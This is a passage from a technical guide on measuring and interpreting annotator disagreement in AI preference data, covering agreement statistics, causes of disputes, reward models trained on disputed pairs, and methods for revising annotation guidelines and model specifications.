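kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators label the same 200 pairs:

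| | Second chooses A | Second chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First chooses A** | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| **First chooses B** | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| **Total** | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Suppose two annotators agree on 150 of 200 pairs, or 75%. The first annotator chooses A 60% of the time and the second 55%. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose A on 33% of pairs (0.60 × 0.55) and both choose B on 18% (0.40 × 0.45), so chance agreement is 51%. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49.

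When one label is much more common than the others, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be very low even when raters agree on most items. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, compared two classifiers that flag controversial questions. The classifiers agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09 because both left most questions unflagged. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, which gives a kappa of exactly 0. The labels barely varied, so this kappa isn't evidence of poor work.

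In preference labels, one answer rarely dominates. If the two responses appear in random order, each annotator chooses A about half the time, and kappa is about twice the agreement rate minus one. Correcting for chance agreement matters more for ratings and rubric criteria, where one answer may dominate.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

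In the example, observed disagreement is 25%. Across both annotators, 57.5% of the labels are A, so two labels drawn at random would differ about 49% of the time. Alpha is also 0.49. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. On an ordered scale, it treats "much better" against "slightly better" as a smaller disagreement than "much better" against "much worse".

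| Measure | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two options in random order |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators who both label every item (a weighted version handles ordered scales) |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same number of labels on every item, in unordered categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Different annotators on different items, missing labels or an ordered scale |

Kraus and Kroll advise against relying on percent agreement at all, but when raters choose between two options shown in random order, it loses no information and is easier to explain. The team should keep the same measure from round to round, because different measures can give different values for the same ratings. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 and an alpha of 0.59 for the same three raters on the same 400 pairs of dementia-care replies.

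### Agreement rates since InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group 77.3%. The second group had taken no screening test, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean better annotators. These figures come from judgements of models derived from GPT-3 in 2022, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

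Recent agreement figures vary widely, and much of the variation seems to come from what people were judging. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who chose the more persuasive of two arguments agreed 56.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had graduate students compare 720 pairs from Anthropic's public data under deliberately general instructions, with "no preference" as a third option. Two students gave the same answer 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40.

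Experts disagree too. *GDPval* (2025) compares work by AI models with work by experienced professionals. When other experts rated a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored the model's work.

More specific questions produce more agreement. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) gave annotators a protocol for comparing two items on four axes. All three annotators chose the same label on 70 of 100 items, and pairwise kappa was 0.67 to 0.77. In *MKA* (2026), raters agreed 99.8% of the time on rubric criteria such as whether a computed value was within tolerance. None of these studies follows one project through several rounds, so they can't show how agreement usually changes as a policy improves.

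### Comparing one round with the next

Agreement can fall between rounds even if every annotator works as carefully as before, because a growing share of pairs are near-ties. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two annotators agree on 79% of pairs whose scores differ by 2, but on just over half of those that differ by 0.2.

As with reward-model accuracy, a team can separate this effect from a real decline by dividing pairs into groups by closeness. It then recalculates the new round's agreement with the old round's mix. The figures here are invented:

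| Closeness | Round 1 share | Round 1 agreement | Round 2 share | Round 2 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference | 50% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Moderate difference | 30% | 62% | 30% | 61% |
| Close | 20% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| **All pairs** | | **69.0%** | | **60.1%** |

Agreement dropped by 8.9 points. If the second round had the same mix of pairs as the first, its agreement would be 0.50 × 79 + 0.30 × 61 + 0.20 × 52, or 68.2%. So agreement fell 8.1 points because the pairs were closer, and only 0.8 points because agreement was lower on pairs of similar closeness.

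The result depends on a sound measure of how close the two responses are in quality. The gap between their automated scores is convenient but may be only weakly related to human agreement. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people agreed on 58.4% of pairs with a small gap in a language-model judge's scores, 51.5% with a medium gap and 58.3% with a large one. A safer measure is a third annotator's rating of how strongly she prefers one response, with her label left out of the agreement rate.

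Even human strength ratings depend on who gives them. In the two-vendor data described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), labels from Scale AI's annotators cluster at "better" for one response or the other, while those from Translated's cluster near a tie. Translated handled the multilingual prompts, which may have been easier, but Wang and colleagues also suspect that the vendors train annotators differently in how strongly to express a preference. A team that changes vendor between rounds could mistake this difference for a change in how close the responses are in quality. Having one group rate a sample from both rounds in the same week avoids this.

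As a second check, the team sends the same pairs, called anchor items, to its annotators in both rounds and compares agreement on them alone. Because the pairs are the same, a drop in agreement suggests a change in the annotators or their instructions. The anchors should include close pairs as well as easy ones, and should be separate from the items that test reward models. With 200 anchors and agreement near 70%, the margin of error on the difference between rounds is about 9 points, so this check detects only a large decline.

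### Asking the same person twice

Repeat labelling, where an annotator judges a pair again without seeing her earlier answer, helps to distinguish unstable choices from stable differences between people. Suppose two annotators picked at random agree half the time. Everyone may be choosing at random, in which case each annotator also agrees with her own earlier choice half the time. Or half of the annotators may choose the shorter response 90% of the time, while the other half choose the longer one 90% of the time. Agreement between annotators would still be 50%, but each would agree with herself 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

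In general, if p is a person's probability of choosing A, then

self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × variance of p across people

A gap near zero means that annotators don't differ consistently, and a large gap means that they do.

Published rates of self-agreement are fairly low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error on that rate is at least 10 points. If people had only two options, a 68% rate would correspond to an 80% chance of making their usual choice each time. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one response much better.

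*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for inconsistency in existing datasets by finding similar prompts and responses that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. The median annotator had done this for more than half of their similar pairs in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, and for about a third in another dataset, PluriHarms. Some of those differences may have been justified, since the items were similar rather than identical.

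Changing the question also changes people's answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev had each student score responses one at a time and, on another occasion, compare them in pairs. With ties counted as a separate answer, a student's scores and comparisons favored the same response in only 60% of cases, about the same as the 59% agreement between two different students who both compared pairs. A team that switches from scores to comparisons between rounds therefore can't treat the old and new labels as interchangeable.

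### Models of annotator reliability

When several annotators label each item, a team can estimate who is reliable without a gold set. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describe it as the basis of many later models. It assumes that each item has one true but hidden label and that each annotator has her own pattern of errors. The calculation runs in a loop:

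1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each label.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing her answers with those guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to annotators with fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the others choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1. The probability that A is the true label is 80%, even though the majority chose B.

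The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true label, which can show, for example, that an annotator misses unsafe responses but rarely flags safe ones. In preference data with random ordering, "A" and "B" have no fixed meaning, so separate rates help only if the team renames the options, for instance as the longer and shorter response.

The method also needs annotators to label enough of the same pairs, but most training pairs get only one label. Later versions partly compensate by assuming that annotators' error rates come from a common distribution, which keeps the estimate for someone with only ten labels near the average. Xu and Jurgens report that this compromise, called partial pooling, tends to work best.

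The assumption that each pair has one true label is a bigger problem. If eight annotators like brief answers and two like detailed ones, the model treats the two as unreliable and gives them less weight on every pair, including those where they correctly spotted a factual error. A team should therefore apply the method to questions with a correct answer, or fit it separately for accuracy and for style.

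### Ten causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of why annotators disagree about chatbot responses. It uses the individual annotators' labels from two datasets whose public versions gave only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each labeled by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with each response scored from 1 to 5 by three to five annotators.

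Zhang and colleagues selected pairs where annotators preferred different responses. They excluded pairs where every annotator had called a tie or expressed only a slight preference. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Agreement across the whole dataset, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The researchers developed their list of causes of disagreement using 100 disputed pairs from each dataset. Three of them then independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each.

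| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself as a server and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Asked whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, one response takes 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two styles of hot pot comes as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
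| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans imitate the poem "Jabberwocky" in different ways | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | One explanation of Schrödinger's cat mentions the Copenhagen interpretation and the other is less technical | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Asked about physically disciplining a pet, one response rejects the idea and the other lists methods | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Given a sum in garbled spelling, one response says it can't be evaluated and the other tries | 4% | 4% |
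| Complying or refusing | Asked for ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government, one response refuses and the other helps | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two responses reject the premise of a loaded question about Latinos in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A response to a question in number theory wrongly suggests the Sieve of Eratosthenes | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. The percentages also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes requests from a dataset designed to test harmlessness, which helps explain why safety and refusals cause some of the disagreement there but hardly any in HelpSteer2.

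Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than from mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker than the table makes it look. They inferred causes by reading the pairs, which can show that two responses differ in length, but not whether length decided anyone's choice or whether an annotator was inattentive. The three researchers agreed moderately about causes, with a kappa just under 0.6. Having the original annotators label the pairs again would be a stronger test, because real preferences should be fairly stable.

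### Reward models and disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, some on the majority label for each pair and some on every annotator's vote. Both kinds scored the two responses in disputed pairs about as far apart as those in agreed pairs, although a good reward model should give two responses similar scores when people are split.

Training on every vote made the reward model less certain about everything, although it ought to help, since a pair with a 2–2 split then pulls the score difference towards zero. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the average predicted chance that people prefer the chosen response fell from 79% to 67%. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 66% to 58%.

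The researchers also measured whether a small score gap could identify disputed pairs. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

Their alternative predicts two numbers for each response, an average score and a variance for how much people's opinions differ. On MultiPref this raised the AUROC from 0.458 to 0.615. Accuracy at predicting individual annotators' choices hardly changed, at 66.4% compared with 66.3% for the ordinary model trained on majority labels. An AUROC of 0.615 is still low. The model might help a team choose which pairs deserve extra labels, but it is far too inaccurate to replace those labels.

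### Data, task and annotator factors

Xu and Jurgens divide the sources of disagreement differently, into three groups. Data factors include ambiguous wording and missing context. Task factors include unclear guidelines, the rating scale, the interface, the order of items, and fatigue from poor working conditions. Annotator factors include personal taste, moral values, social background, and inconsistency. They also separate systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation.

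The ten causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences* describe how the two responses in a pair differ, so they leave out almost all task factors. For example, annotators may disagree about length only because the guidelines don't mention it. Dividing causes into data, task, and annotator factors is more useful for comparing rounds, since a policy update mostly changes the data, a revised rating form changes the task, and a new vendor changes the annotators.

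Dsouza and Kovatchev found little overlap between the items on which students disagreed strongly when scoring responses and those on which they disagreed strongly when comparing them. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the task than on the item. But each item had only two labels, so chance strongly affects which items look difficult, and the overlap would be small even if some items really were harder.

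Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of their annotators at a time. The models predicted the remaining annotators' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the annotators whose choices they were trained on. The annotators therefore seem to have differed only modestly, but OpenAI had screened them and given them the same training, which may have made them more alike.

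### Sorting disputed pairs

To decide what to do about disagreement, a team needs to know the cause of each dispute as well as the overall rate. The procedure below combines steps from several of these studies, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It starts with a random sample of perhaps 200 disputed pairs, each with a short written reason from every annotator. Wang and colleagues required such reasons for HelpSteer3, at 10 to 50 words each.

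1. **Repeat the judgement.** A few days later, the original annotators label the pair again without seeing any earlier answers. If someone changes her label and can name what she missed, the cause was an error. If she changes it and can give no reason, the pair is probably a near-tie, and the team should record it as one.
2. **Check the facts.** A specialist looks for a fault that decides the comparison. If only a specialist could have found it, the cause is a lack of expertise.
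3. **Compare readings of the prompt.** If the reasons assume different requests, the prompt is ambiguous.
4. **Search the guidelines.** If the reasons concern a feature that the guidelines don't cover and the team wants a consistent answer, a rule is missing.
5. **Separate taste from values.** The team asks each annotator whether the other response would be acceptable for a user who wanted it. If everyone says yes, the difference is one of taste. If someone thinks no user should receive it, the difference is one of values.

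| Cause | Invented example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One annotator overlooked that a reply is in the wrong language | Correct the label and tell the annotator |
| Lack of expertise | Only a pharmacist notices a wrong dose | Send such prompts to specialists and have them relabel similar pairs |
| Ambiguous prompt | "Make it shorter" follows two different texts | Leave the pair out, or use the prompt to teach the policy to ask which text |
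| Missing rule | Annotators disagree about an unrequested picture | Pass the pair to whoever maintains the guidelines, then relabel it |
| Taste | One poem rhymes strictly and the other loosely | Keep every vote |
| Value difference | A request for a prank that might humiliate a colleague | Have the people responsible for the product's policy decide, and record the dissent |

Two people should sort the pairs independently, since *Diverging Preferences* reports that even its own researchers often assigned different causes. With 200 pairs, a cause that accounts for 30% of them has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is precise enough to show which causes need the most work.

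A team can run a cheaper version before each batch. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) first had all ten annotators label about 50 items per task. They then answered the annotators' questions, revised the guidelines and collected five independent labels on each of 1,500 items. The tasks involved classification and extraction rather than preferences. Fleiss' kappa still ranged from 0.39 for judging medical privacy to 0.84 for sorting billing questions into 31 categories, so clearer guidelines don't remove all disagreement.

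A team also should not try to remove all disagreement by adding rules. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a study of television violence in which the researchers worked hard to achieve high agreement. Their coding scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders agreed on a classification that few viewers would have accepted.

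### Filtering disagreement out or modelling it

Researchers disagree about what to do with disputed labels in training. Some treat them as noise and remove them. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. The reward models they trained on the filtered data beat the previous best by about 10 points on two public benchmarks. But the data also had new prompts and specialist annotators, so filtering may explain little of the gain.

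Filtering out disagreement automatically raises agreement, so high agreement afterward isn't evidence that the filtering works. HelpSteer3's weighted kappa of 0.890 was measured after filtering. With two options and five annotators, at least three must always agree, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement even if every annotator guessed. Dsouza and Kovatchev's kappa for preferences likewise rose from 0.40 to 0.64 when they removed the 13% of pairs with the strongest disagreement.

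A fair test of filtering needs judges who took no part in it. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) reports such a test for grammar correction. Its filter kept pairs on which three language-model judges were unanimous and discarded those on which they split two to one. Separate human annotators judged 50 pairs of each kind. Where they reached a consensus, they supported the models' label on 24 of 31 kept pairs (77.4%) and 11 of 19 discarded pairs (57.9%). With so few pairs, chance could account for the difference. In the CharacterFlywheel experiment with three annotators per pair, training only on unanimous pairs brought no clear benefit.

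The opposite approach treats disagreement among annotators as information. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) converts their votes into fractions. If three of four annotators choose A, a reward model can learn a target of 75%, whereas the majority label would be the same as for a 4–0 vote.

Learning from fractions this way is mathematically the same as training on every vote. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on every vote, and the models did not learn to recognise disputed pairs. Their model with a separate variance did better, but they didn't train a policy with it, so their work doesn't show whether users would notice an improvement.

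Zhang and colleagues recommend filtering evaluation prompts so that general ability is tested only on those where people largely agree. They examined the 50 prompts that their reward model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark with a language-model judge. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. A model that refuses such requests as a matter of policy therefore loses points for reasons unrelated to its ability. Rather than filter these prompts out, a team with its own rule on refusals can keep them and label them by that rule.

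Removing labels is easiest to justify when a question has a correct answer and hardest when it is a matter of taste. A single filter for a whole dataset ignores this difference, and it loses more useful data as the policy improves. In the two invented rounds above, dropping every disputed pair would discard 31% of the first round and 40% of the second. Of the pairs dropped from the second round, 60% would be close pairs, which are the most useful for training the next reward model. Storing every individual vote with the annotator's reason takes almost no extra storage and lets the team revise its filtering decisions later, which it couldn't do with only the majority labels.

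## Revising the guidelines from disagreements

Some of the disputes in a batch come from a rule that is missing or unclear, and the team can reduce them by changing the annotation guidelines. The revision cycle has seven steps:

1. Group the disputes that share a missing or unclear rule.
2. Draft a change.
3. Test it on new disputed pairs with annotators who took no part in the discussion.
4. Check that pairs the team has already settled keep their labels.
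5. Issue a numbered version of the guidelines.
6. Retrain the annotators.
7. Relabel the stored pairs that the change affects.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole cycle on preference data, but there is evidence on several of the steps.

### Drafting and testing a rule

Suppose a team sorts 200 disputed pairs and finds that 22 of them concern whether an answer about money should recommend seeing a financial adviser. Some annotators reward this advice as responsible, while others mark it down as padding. The guidelines don't cover this.

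The guideline maintainer drafts a rule. Annotators should prefer the response with the advice if the user is about to make a large decision that is hard to reverse, such as cashing in a pension. Otherwise they should ignore the advice. The draft includes an example of each case and explains the reason for the distinction, which helps annotators with cases the maintainer didn't foresee.

The annotators who argued about the 22 pairs already know what the rule is meant to achieve, so their agreement is weak evidence that the new wording is clear. The team recruits people who haven't followed the discussion and gives them new disputed pairs on the same subject. A randomly chosen half of these recruits use the old guidelines, and the other half use the new ones. If the team expects agreement to rise from 55% to 70%, it needs about 165 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the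 change.

The group with the old guidelines is necessary because the team chose pairs that annotators had disagreed on. Some of those disagreements arose only because one annotator made a slip, so agreement would rise on a second labelling even if the guidelines stayed the same.

Agreement can also rise because everyone misreads the new rule the same way. To catch this, the maintainer labels the test pairs in advance, and the team counts how often annotators reach the intended answer.

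A new rule can also change how annotators label pairs it wasn't meant for. Annotators who have just read a rule about financial advice may start to reward warnings in recipes. Both groups should therefore label perhaps 300 settled pairs that the rule shouldn't change. If the group with the old guidelines disagrees with the settled label on 4% of these pairs and the group with the new guidelines on 9%, the gap is about two and a half standard errors, and the rule needs a narrower condition.

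### Criteria that change during grading

People often find out what they want only by judging responses. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers design automated checks for a language model's output. The standard task was to extract names from 100 tweets. The developers graded outputs as good or bad while a tool called EvalGen turned their criteria into checks and selected those that best matched their grades.

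Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Several participants went back to change earlier grades. One instead tried to stay consistent, and twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable. Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs.

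The study was small. Each session lasted 45 to 75 minutes, and participants, unlike hired annotators, could choose their own criteria. But hired annotators may reinterpret a rule too, without telling anyone. A team can check for this by showing annotators some of their earliest pairs again at the end of a batch.

Drift also affects the maintainer, who should read responses from the current policy before drafting anything. One developer thought everyone should have to look at 20 outputs first. A short pilot before the batch, like the one Ke and colleagues ran, also helps.

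A change of criteria may not be an improvement. The two developers who relaxed their proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. If a maintainer relaxes a rule mainly because the policy keeps breaking it, the policy's behaviour determines the standard used to judge the policy.

### Anthropic's instruction to choose the more harmful response

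Disagreement can reveal an unclear instruction, but not a clear one that asks for the wrong thing. The data Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic in 2022 contain an example. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked the model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two responses at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response.

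Suppose a user asks how to get past a bank's alarm. One response lists the steps, and the other gives a vaguer version of the same plan. The annotator correctly marks the detailed plan as more harmful, so in training the vaguer plan counts as the better response, even though a good answer would decline to help. In other pairs the less harmful response may have been an excellent refusal, but the label recorded only that the other one was worse. The data therefore never showed which answers to a harmful request were good.

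The instruction also made conversations get worse as they went on, while conversations about helpfulness improved. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they acknowledged that it was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior" and believed it caused subtle problems in RLHF.

It is hard to say how much damage the instruction did. Reward models trained mainly on one of the two datasets did much worse than chance on the other, but some of that conflict would exist without the instruction, since the most helpful answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful one. Reward models trained on a mixture of the two did well on both.

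A team can keep the provocative conversations but change what it asks annotators. Nie and colleagues did something similar to test whether Meta's chat characters kept to their descriptions. Annotators mildly challenged a character, marked whether each of its two responses violated its description, and wrote a better response if both did. Using this method with harmful requests would give the team a good answer to train on even when the model produced none.

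The maintainer can often catch such a fault before a batch begins by labeling 20 pairs under the draft instructions and reading the responses that training would reward. If several are responses nobody would want from the policy, the question put to annotators is wrong, even if they agree on the answer.

### Using models to find gaps and contradictions

Having several language models apply the same rules can expose faults in the rules before annotators run into them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this with model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. Specifications cover more than annotation guidelines but can have the same faults.

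The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that brought the two values into conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for the board promising that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by half, with no caveats. They also had each request rewritten to favour one value or the other, producing more than 410,000 scenarios in total.

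Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. The researchers measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the scores for each value and taking the larger of the two. For example, scores of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 have a standard deviation of 0.5, while scores of 6, 6, 5, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 2.3. They counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement.

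The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec, with three language models as judges. In 1,000 random scenarios, a majority of the judges found fault with all five answers 1.1% of the time. In 1,000 scenarios on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the rate was 5.1%. When the researchers grouped scenarios by level of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% in the lowest group to 9.7% in the highest. If five quite different answers to a scenario all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to follow in that scenario.

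The researchers read some of these cases and found several kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Answering a request breaks a safety rule, but refusing it breaks the rule to assume good intentions | Decide which rule takes priority, and when |
| Vague term | Two answers about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions take opposite sides, and both fail a test of objectivity | Define objectivity for questions of this kind |
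| Missing distinction | All the models refuse to explain how to build a weapon for self-defence, but only some suggest safer alternatives, and every answer passes | Add a rule that favours the more helpful refusal |

The judges often disagreed too. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and their overall kappa was 0.42. One answer gave a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 passed it because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. Adding a sentence to the guidelines on whether deliberate omissions count as inaccuracies would settle that dispute.

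The failure rates are weaker evidence of faulty rules than they seem. The researchers counted a verdict of "ambiguous" as a failure, so vague rules raised the rate by definition. All five models tested might also share a weakness, and one of them, o3, was also a judge. Even in the sample with strong disagreement, about 95% of scenarios had at least one answer that passed.

The method is still an easy way to find cases for a maintainer to read. A team could have three language models apply its draft guidelines to 500 recent pairs, then study the models' reasons wherever their verdicts differ. The team should also read some unanimous verdicts, because models that misread a guideline in the same way will give the same verdict.

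### Who decides a question of values

Some disputes remain even when the rule is clear, because people want different rules. If 70% of one vendor's annotators want the model to refuse to write a joke about a religion, another vendor's annotators might still split the other way. The majority's view is evidence, but it doesn't give annotators the authority to decide for everyone who uses the product.

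The team should decide in advance who has the authority to settle disagreements. This should normally be someone accountable for the product's behaviour, who consults lawyers, safety staff or affected groups as the question requires. Annotators contribute cases and reasons. The maintainer turns the decision into a rule, but shouldn't end up making the decision through the choice of wording. The team should write down the decision, the reason for it, the strongest objection, and what would lead them to reconsider.

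OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to bring public opinion into such decisions. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts whose ideal answer was a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their choices, scored a set of prepared criteria and wrote their own.

OpenAI compared participants' rankings of responses with those of a reasoning model that ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. Participants didn't comment on the Spec itself. They agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

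The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. The model that applied the Spec had also trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes covered political content. Reviewers considered risks that participants judging one answer at a time couldn't see, such as a permissive rule making mass manipulation easier. OpenAI was less likely to change more fundamental rules.

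OpenAI consulted the participants but kept the final choice for itself. That is defensible, since a person ranking four answers hasn't considered what happens when a model gives the same answer to millions of people. But OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limitations of the work. It also didn't ask the participants whether the proposals it derived from their rankings matched what they had meant.

When users legitimately want different things, the team can write the user's preference into the prompt instead of choosing a single answer. Annotators who can't agree whether a reply should include crude humour may agree easily once they know whether the user wants it.

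### Revisions drafted by a language model

Reading hundreds of disputes is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. OpenAI tested two methods on its survey data. In the automated method, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that made the ranking model agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the data and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them.

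The researcher noticed that participants would probably have wanted the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation. The automated method missed this. But a researcher can't read the reasons given by a much larger group. The automated method also depends on how the ranking model interprets the Spec, so a different model could lead to different rules.

Two experiments on medical text give firmer numbers because the correct labels were already known. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, had GPT-4o mark disease names in research abstracts. A moderator, also GPT-4o, then compared the results with expert labels on five abstracts, explained the errors and revised the guidelines. In another version, a human expert revised the guidelines using the moderator's report.

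The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of marked names that are correct with the share of correct names that the model found. A perfect score is 1. Composite mentions are phrases that refer to two or more diseases at once.

| Instructions | All mentions | Composite mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Original guidelines | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Guidelines revised by GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.24 |
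| Guidelines revised by a human expert | 0.58 | 0.07 |

The human expert's revision did best overall, but it almost eliminated correct labels for composite mentions. The model's revision also made those labels less accurate. A team that looked only at the overall score would have accepted both revisions, so the check on settled items should cover each category separately.

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) uses a more careful procedure with newer models. The model compares the most common group of errors with cases it already gets right and explains the difference. It then writes one general rule, with a condition, an instruction and an exception, and inserts it into the guidelines. Its prompt includes known correct cases and an instruction not to change them. The process repeats until agreement with the expert labels reaches a target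 or stops improving.

The researchers revised the guidelines using 10 documents and tested them on 100 others. Across three datasets and three models, revision typically raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.03. The original guidelines sometimes helped much more. On the disease dataset, they raised GPT-5's score from 0.46 to 0.73, and revision raised it to 0.76. The gains from revision were statistically significant on every dataset for Gemini but on none for DeepSeek.

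GPT-5's first revision on the 10 documents shows that a rule can have effects beyond its target. One kind of missed label fell from seven cases to one, and five mistakes of another kind also disappeared. But the revision introduced new false labels even though the prompt had listed correct cases as a safeguard, so revisions still need to be tested.

These methods would be harder to apply to preferences, because the disease labels provided a fixed target, while a disputed preference has no agreed answer until someone decides on one. A language model can group disputes, suggest wording and find affected pairs, but it can't use existing labels to determine which side of a value dispute should win.

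### Agreement without better labels

A rule can raise agreement and still make the data worse. One way is overfitting, where the wording fits a few disputes but not later ones. Suppose a maintainer tries ten wordings, each on 50 pairs, and true agreement is 60% for all of them. Each measured agreement rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best of the ten will be about 71% on average by luck alone.

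To avoid this, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend holding out a labelled set and choosing the target level of agreement before starting. Their advice is about instructions for language models, but it applies equally well to instructions for people. The team can stop revising when it reaches the target, then use the held-out set to get an unbiased estimate of how well the final wording works.

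Arbitrary conventions can raise agreement even more easily. Suppose 30% of pairs are near-ties, on which annotators agree 52% of the time. If the team tells them to choose the shorter response whenever they are unsure, agreement on those pairs might rise to 95%, which adds about 13 points to the overall rate without making anyone better at judging quality. The reward model then learns that people prefer short answers, and the policy learns to write them. Recording ties instead would give lower agreement but more accurate labels.

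Conventions are sometimes necessary. A project that counts diseases, for example, needs a rule for borderline terms. In the disease dataset, experts labelled "tumour" as a disease because their medical vocabulary lists it as a synonym for a kind of disease, although a tumour is strictly a mass of tissue. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues also note that experts would probably label some terms differently today, such as one that names both a disease and a gene. In preference data, a convention is safest when it affects how people record a judgement but not which response the policy learns to imitate.

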